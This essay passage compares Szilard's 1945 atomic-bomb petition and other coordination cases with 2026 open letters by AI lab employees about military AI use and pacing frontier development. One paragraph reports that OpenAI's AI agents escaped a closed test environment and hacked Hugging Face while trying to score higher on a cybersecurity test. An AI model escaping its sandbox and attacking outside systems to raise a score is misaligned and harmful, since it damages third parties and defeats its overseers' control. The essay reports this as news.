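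The physicist Leo Szilard collected signatures for two versions of a petition to President Truman. The 3 July version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. Szilard then softened the request to broaden support. The second version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bombs unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. It had 70 signatures, including Szilard's.

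The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how Szilard's petition never reached Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, insisted that it go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, when the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, was in Europe with Truman. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and Stimson never saw it either.

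Secrecy also kept the agreement from spreading. Many people on the project didn't know they were building a bomb, so they could not sign the petition. At Oak Ridge, another project site, it attracted signatures quickly until the military stopped it, arguing that it revealed that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb, J. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it. The results of the Chicago poll first appeared in print in 1948 (JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). A few people in charge therefore knew about the agreement, but it was not common knowledge among the scientists, let alone the public.

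But publicity might not have been enough, because some government advisers knew about the disagreement and had rejected a demonstration of the bomb on its merits. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) told the government in June that scientists' opinions were "not unanimous". They described the case for a demonstration, but said they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and that scientists had no special competence in the political and military questions.

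The Chicago scientists had little power to force a different decision. The bomb was almost finished, and they could not withdraw the work they had already done. Truman might have made the same choice even if he had read the petition. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, thought the petition was a good idea but believed the military had already decided to use the bomb.

Signing also carried risks. Two lists in the government's files divided the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate. Few signers kept working on weapons after the war, although some left because of their own moral objections.

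AI lab staff have two advantages over the Chicago scientists. They can make their views public as long as they do not disclose confidential information, and their employers still need them to build the next model. But a survey could have as little effect as the poll did if executives already know that staff are worried and have decided to continue for other reasons.

### The conditions that helped, and whether AI meets them

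Some conditions made coordination easier in the more successful cases, but none was present in all of them. The table compares these cases with a joint slowdown by frontier labs.

| Case | Enforceable rule | Small group | Visible compliance | Modest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey helmets | Yes, by the league | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Footbinding | Public pledges, later a ban | Locally | Yes | Yes, once enough families joined |
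| Leipzig | No | No | Yes | No, at least at first |
| Recombinant DNA | Partly, through funding | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Mirror life | Not yet | Yes | Partly | Yes, for most researchers |
| AI slowdown | Not internationally | Few labs, but rival countries | Partly | Only for a short delay |

Famous cases also make action seem more likely than it is. Suppose 100 groups discover that they privately agree, and 10 then change course. If historians write about all 10 successes but only 2 of the 90 failures, a reader will see 10 successes in 12 cases and might conclude that agreement usually leads to action. The Chicago petition failed but is well known because the atomic bomb was so important, while hardly anyone would remember a failed petition about a minor issue.

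The hockey league and the NIH could enforce their rules, the league by keeping a player off the ice and the NIH by refusing to fund a researcher. No authority has such power over both American and Chinese labs. Schelling notes that if enough outsiders hunt whales without restraint, restraint won't be worthwhile for the other whalers, even if all of them practice it. The success of an AI agreement would likewise depend on both how many labs joined and how capable the remaining labs were.

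There are fewer frontier AI labs than there were teams in the hockey league, so their leaders could easily meet. The 11 scientists who signed Berg's 1974 letter included several of the people best placed to do the recombinant DNA experiments it asked researchers to put off. An agreement among a few lab leaders could likewise include the people best placed to build advanced AI, though they answer to investors and governments. But with so few labs, one refusal could ruin the agreement, whereas an agreement to wear helmets in hockey could survive one player going without.

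**Visible compliance.** Everyone in an arena can see which hockey players are wearing helmets, and a family can find out before a wedding whether the bride's feet are bound. AI training is much harder to see. Labs could more easily check whether a rival had released a model or let outside evaluators test it, so an agreement about releases would be easier to monitor than one about training. But it would not stop a lab from secretly using a powerful model to build the next one.

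Biologists gave up little when they postponed some experiments for months, because they could work on others in the meantime. A six-week delay in training is similar, but a pause of several years would set a lab back far more. The sacrifice may also grow or shrink as more people join. Each family that gave up footbinding made it easier for the next, because it added possible husbands and wives. Schelling's whalers, however, gain more from breaking ranks as others hold back, because there are more whales left to catch. If a long AI pause worked like the whaling example, each lab that joined would leave more of the market to any lab that refused, and a pledge alone would probably not hold.

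## The 2026 letters by AI company employees

AI company employees twice tried to make their views common knowledge in 2026. In February, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their employers to refuse some military uses of AI. In July, staff at several labs asked the US government to help build tools for pacing AI development. These letters are the closest thing so far to a real test of the argument about hidden agreement, although the February letter wasn't about pace and the July letter didn't ask anyone to slow down.

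### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Employees at Google and OpenAI, which were also negotiating with the Pentagon, published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the employees accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

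The letter's signatories were describing an assurance game, in which both companies would hold out if each trusted the other to do so. They hoped to build that trust by creating "shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*).

The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, verified signatures but let people withhold their names. By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed. The total soon passed 450, with about half of the signatories named, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. *Google and OpenAI employees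 back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March.

Granovetter's threshold model would predict this sort of growth if people were waiting for others to sign first. But the letter was also in the news, and many later signers may not have heard of it earlier.

The signers on 28 February made up about 0.3% of the staff at Alphabet, Google's parent, which had nearly 200,000 employees, and about 1% at OpenAI, which had fewer than 10,000. But most Alphabet employees don't build advanced AI, and the share of signers among those who do was probably much higher.

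### What the companies agreed with the Pentagon

Altman announced a deal for OpenAI on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed, so his staff's letter had little time to influence him.

OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI argued that the deal still kept both of Anthropic's limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI staff with security clearance would stay involved.

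The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI offered no proof of this. The published clause on autonomous weapons is also narrower than it first appears, because it stops the models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI's better argument is that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, which a cloud-only deal doesn't allow.

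On 2 March, OpenAI announced an extra clause that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The employees' letter may have helped bring this about, but staff were not the only source of pressure. Customers were boycotting ChatGPT over the deal, and Altman publicly apologised for it, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic".

Google confirmed its own deal on 28 April. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that the deal allows "any lawful government purpose". A day earlier, according to The Next Web, more than 580 Google employees had signed a new letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse. The signatories included hundreds of AI researchers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

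*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes legal experts who thought Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's. Google's contract states that its models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but the experts said this would not bind the Pentagon. Google said it was proud to support national security. It had kept some limits, and in February it left a $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review.

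The companies' ignorance of each other's positions can't have been the main obstacle to holding out, because Anthropic had refused in public and OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits before signing. The letter added information about the views of some employees, who don't negotiate contracts.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon had shown executives the consequences of refusing. It labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a designation the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. Nolan reports that it also ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. These penalties changed the companies' incentives, while the letter's signers were trying to change what the companies believed about each other.

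More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic when it challenged the label in court. But the protest never became common knowledge inside Google. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues were unaware of the Pentagon deal, and that some didn't know about the staff letter because the company had said nothing about the subject internally.

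Google employees had won a similar fight in 2018. Thousands protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. She also thought layoffs had weakened employees' influence. In 2026, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was only doing what its competitors did.

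### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the July letter, according to Notebookcheck. The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

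A copy of the list from 28 July, the day of publication, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier* listed 1,171 the next day, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August.

About 86% of the people who had signed the letter by 2 August did so by the end of the first day. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that rumours of a petition spread that morning and the letter came out in the afternoon with more than 1,100 signatures. Most signers had therefore agreed before the list was public, though the organisers may have told them about some of the famous names. This protected them from being the first to sign publicly, much as an escrow would.

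Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, compared the number of signatures from each company on the first evening with the number of people who listed that company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google percentage is probably too high. Trask seems to have counted signers from all of Google, including at least one from its cloud business, but divided by a number close to Google DeepMind's workforce alone. If he had divided by Alphabet's roughly 200,000 employees, the share would have been 0.1%. Meta employees added another 62 signatures on the first day.

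Senior people were much more likely to sign than these percentages suggest. Those who signed included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg also signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because he thought the statement "helps establish common knowledge". It probably did, since the press widely reported the letter and its best-known signers. Schulman added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

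### Was it hidden dissent?

The letter is much weaker evidence that lab staff had secretly wanted a slowdown. It asked for the option to slow down, and people could sign without wanting to use that option soon. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he didn't know whether or when slowing down might be necessary. In a comment that thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he said that most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". If Grace and colleagues had asked him which rate of AI progress would make him most optimistic, he might well have chosen a faster one.

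Other signers wanted much more. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Drake Thomas of Anthropic estimated a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger signed while working at Anthropic. By the end of September, Coxon had resigned in protest and Hubinger had publicly explained why he was staying. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how much slowing a person wants or what they would give up for it.

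Signing also took less courage than dissent usually does. Anthropic employees were agreeing with their chief executive. OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. Some people may have signed to please their managers. But both companies officially endorsed the letter only after it was published. Engineers who signed before then might not have known that their employer would approve, which could be one reason so many signatories withheld their names.

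Meta's signers are better candidates for dissenters. On the day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the letter. But only 62 Meta employees signed on the first day, too few to suggest a hidden majority.

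Some of the concern was also new. On 21 July, a week before the letter came out, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". According to the AI Daily Brief, the incident was almost certainly the main catalyst for the letter. Any signers who began to worry only after the disclosure had not been hiding their opinion for years.

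In June, Anthropic had already called for a way to coordinate a pause, so at least some of the concern predated the hack. A survey from early July would show how many of the signers already held that view. We also can't tell whether the number of signatures surprised staff without a record of what they expected.

The letter did surprise some people outside the labs. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had helped write a plan for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded on 27 and 28 July, reports that he and his co-authors gave something like this plan a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo revised his personal forecasts after the letter came out, and thezvi describes him as substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely. Kokotajlo said the letter was the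 main reason, though other evidence from the previous two months also contributed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, also became more hopeful. He points out that such a revision probably has two parts, because the forecaster learns that lab staff are willing to sign and also expects their signatures to influence other people. Only the first part is about hidden agreement. Kokotajlo could still have become more optimistic if he had correctly guessed how many people would sign but had not expected anyone to organise a letter.

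### Too timid or too self-interested

Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it greatly understated the danger. He objected to its opening, which describes a dramatically better future as possible but "not guaranteed". He compared the signers to engineers who advertise a bridge's benefits to commuters while experts argue over whether its chance of collapse is closer to 2% or 90%. He also disliked the phrase "emerging risks", because the public might take it to mean hacking incidents when some signers meant the end of humanity. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated AI research accelerated out of control.

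Mowshowitz shared some of these complaints but defended the letter. He thought that the word "stop" would have driven away many signers, and that the letter was deliberately ambiguous. In his view, it could not have been much more explicit without losing important names.

He is probably right about how to collect signatures, but the ambiguity limits what the letter could reveal. The letter made the wording of its request common knowledge, but mostly not the signers' reasons. If one engineer signed because she fears extinction and another because he wants time to fix software vulnerabilities, each could see the other's name without learning why the other signed.

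Opponents suspected that the leading companies were protecting themselves. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, thought it was outrageous for the two leading labs to ask the government to promote limits on the whole industry. He also argued that a global pacing body would fail to constrain China and would leave America more vulnerable. Zuckerberg argued that week that wide access to AI was a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments.

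Thierer's suspicion is partly reasonable. Many lab employees own shares in their companies and would benefit if expensive rules kept newcomers out. But limits on the most capable models would first affect the companies that make them. OpenAI had also just signed a separate open letter that defended open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models help newcomers compete, so OpenAI's support for them doesn't fit a simple plan to shut rivals out. Anthropic didn't sign that letter, though its chief executive said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

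Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, asked why the signers didn't simply stop. They had answered in the letter, citing "intense competitive pressure". The researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks that answer is wrong. He argues that the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger has become so great that a lab should stop even if it stops alone. He also argues that its example would make it easier for others to follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Irving's argument, was not yet convinced but had become less sure of his own view after the recent incidents.

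The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. The signers asked for an international effort rather than a slowdown by the United States alone, but they didn't explain how to persuade China to join.

The AI Daily Brief made the more practical criticism that the signers included co-founders and chief scientists who could have proposed a date, or a first draft of the criteria for slowing down. Neither 2026 letter committed its signers to do anything. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that employee letters work when they put pressure on managers, as in 2023, when OpenAI staff demanded Altman's return. Those employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, so the board risked losing most of the company's employees.

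### What the letter changed

The letter's clearest effects came within weeks. The endorsements by OpenAI and Anthropic were direct responses to it. Bernie Sanders also cited it in August, when he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to demand that they pause AI development. He told them that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button". The signatories had asked for something weaker, and many of them opposed the pause he demanded. Sanders had other reasons to write, including the Hugging Face attack and the companies' past promises to stop if their models became too dangerous.

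On 18 September, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders had in effect formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The letter was at most background to the lawsuit, which was about what the leaders had said. thezvi had also noted in July that SpaceX's AI business was the one conspicuous absence from the list of signers.

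American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, but each company may decide on its own to produce less, even if its rivals do the same. An executive who announces that his lab would slow down if others did is close to the line between an independent decision and an agreement. According to the theory of common knowledge, labs should make such announcements to build trust, but the announcements may also help someone accuse them of collusion. A joint request to the government is safer because American law generally protects competitors who petition together.

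Geoff Penington, who signed the July letter at OpenAI, had already mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

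On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Amodei had signed the July letter, but it may not have led to the delay. Anthropic had argued in June that the world should be able to slow down, so he may have signed the letter and postponed the training run for the same earlier reasons. He said no incident had prompted the postponement.

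Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The postponement should be much shorter than the delay because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its rivals are still training. Anthropic's researchers may also use the extra weeks to make the eventual training run more efficient.

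**OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply.** Altman and Brockman published their proposal for limits on the same day as Amodei's announcement. Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of words in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the *i*th word before seeing it. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) A model that gave every correct word a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and a probability of 50% would make it 2. Labs might agree, for example, not to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown their safeguards were adequate.

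Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published its perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a lab rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model.

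Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July letter, and their companies were now doing roughly what Schulman had hoped for, starting to design a way to coordinate before the government did. But much else had happened since July, including OpenAI's pause in training in September and Coxon's resignation, which had alarmed Congress. Either could have led to the same proposals without any letter. If the letter did contribute, it probably made the subject easier to raise, because an executive who proposed limits in November already knew that senior scientists at rival labs had asked for a way to set them.
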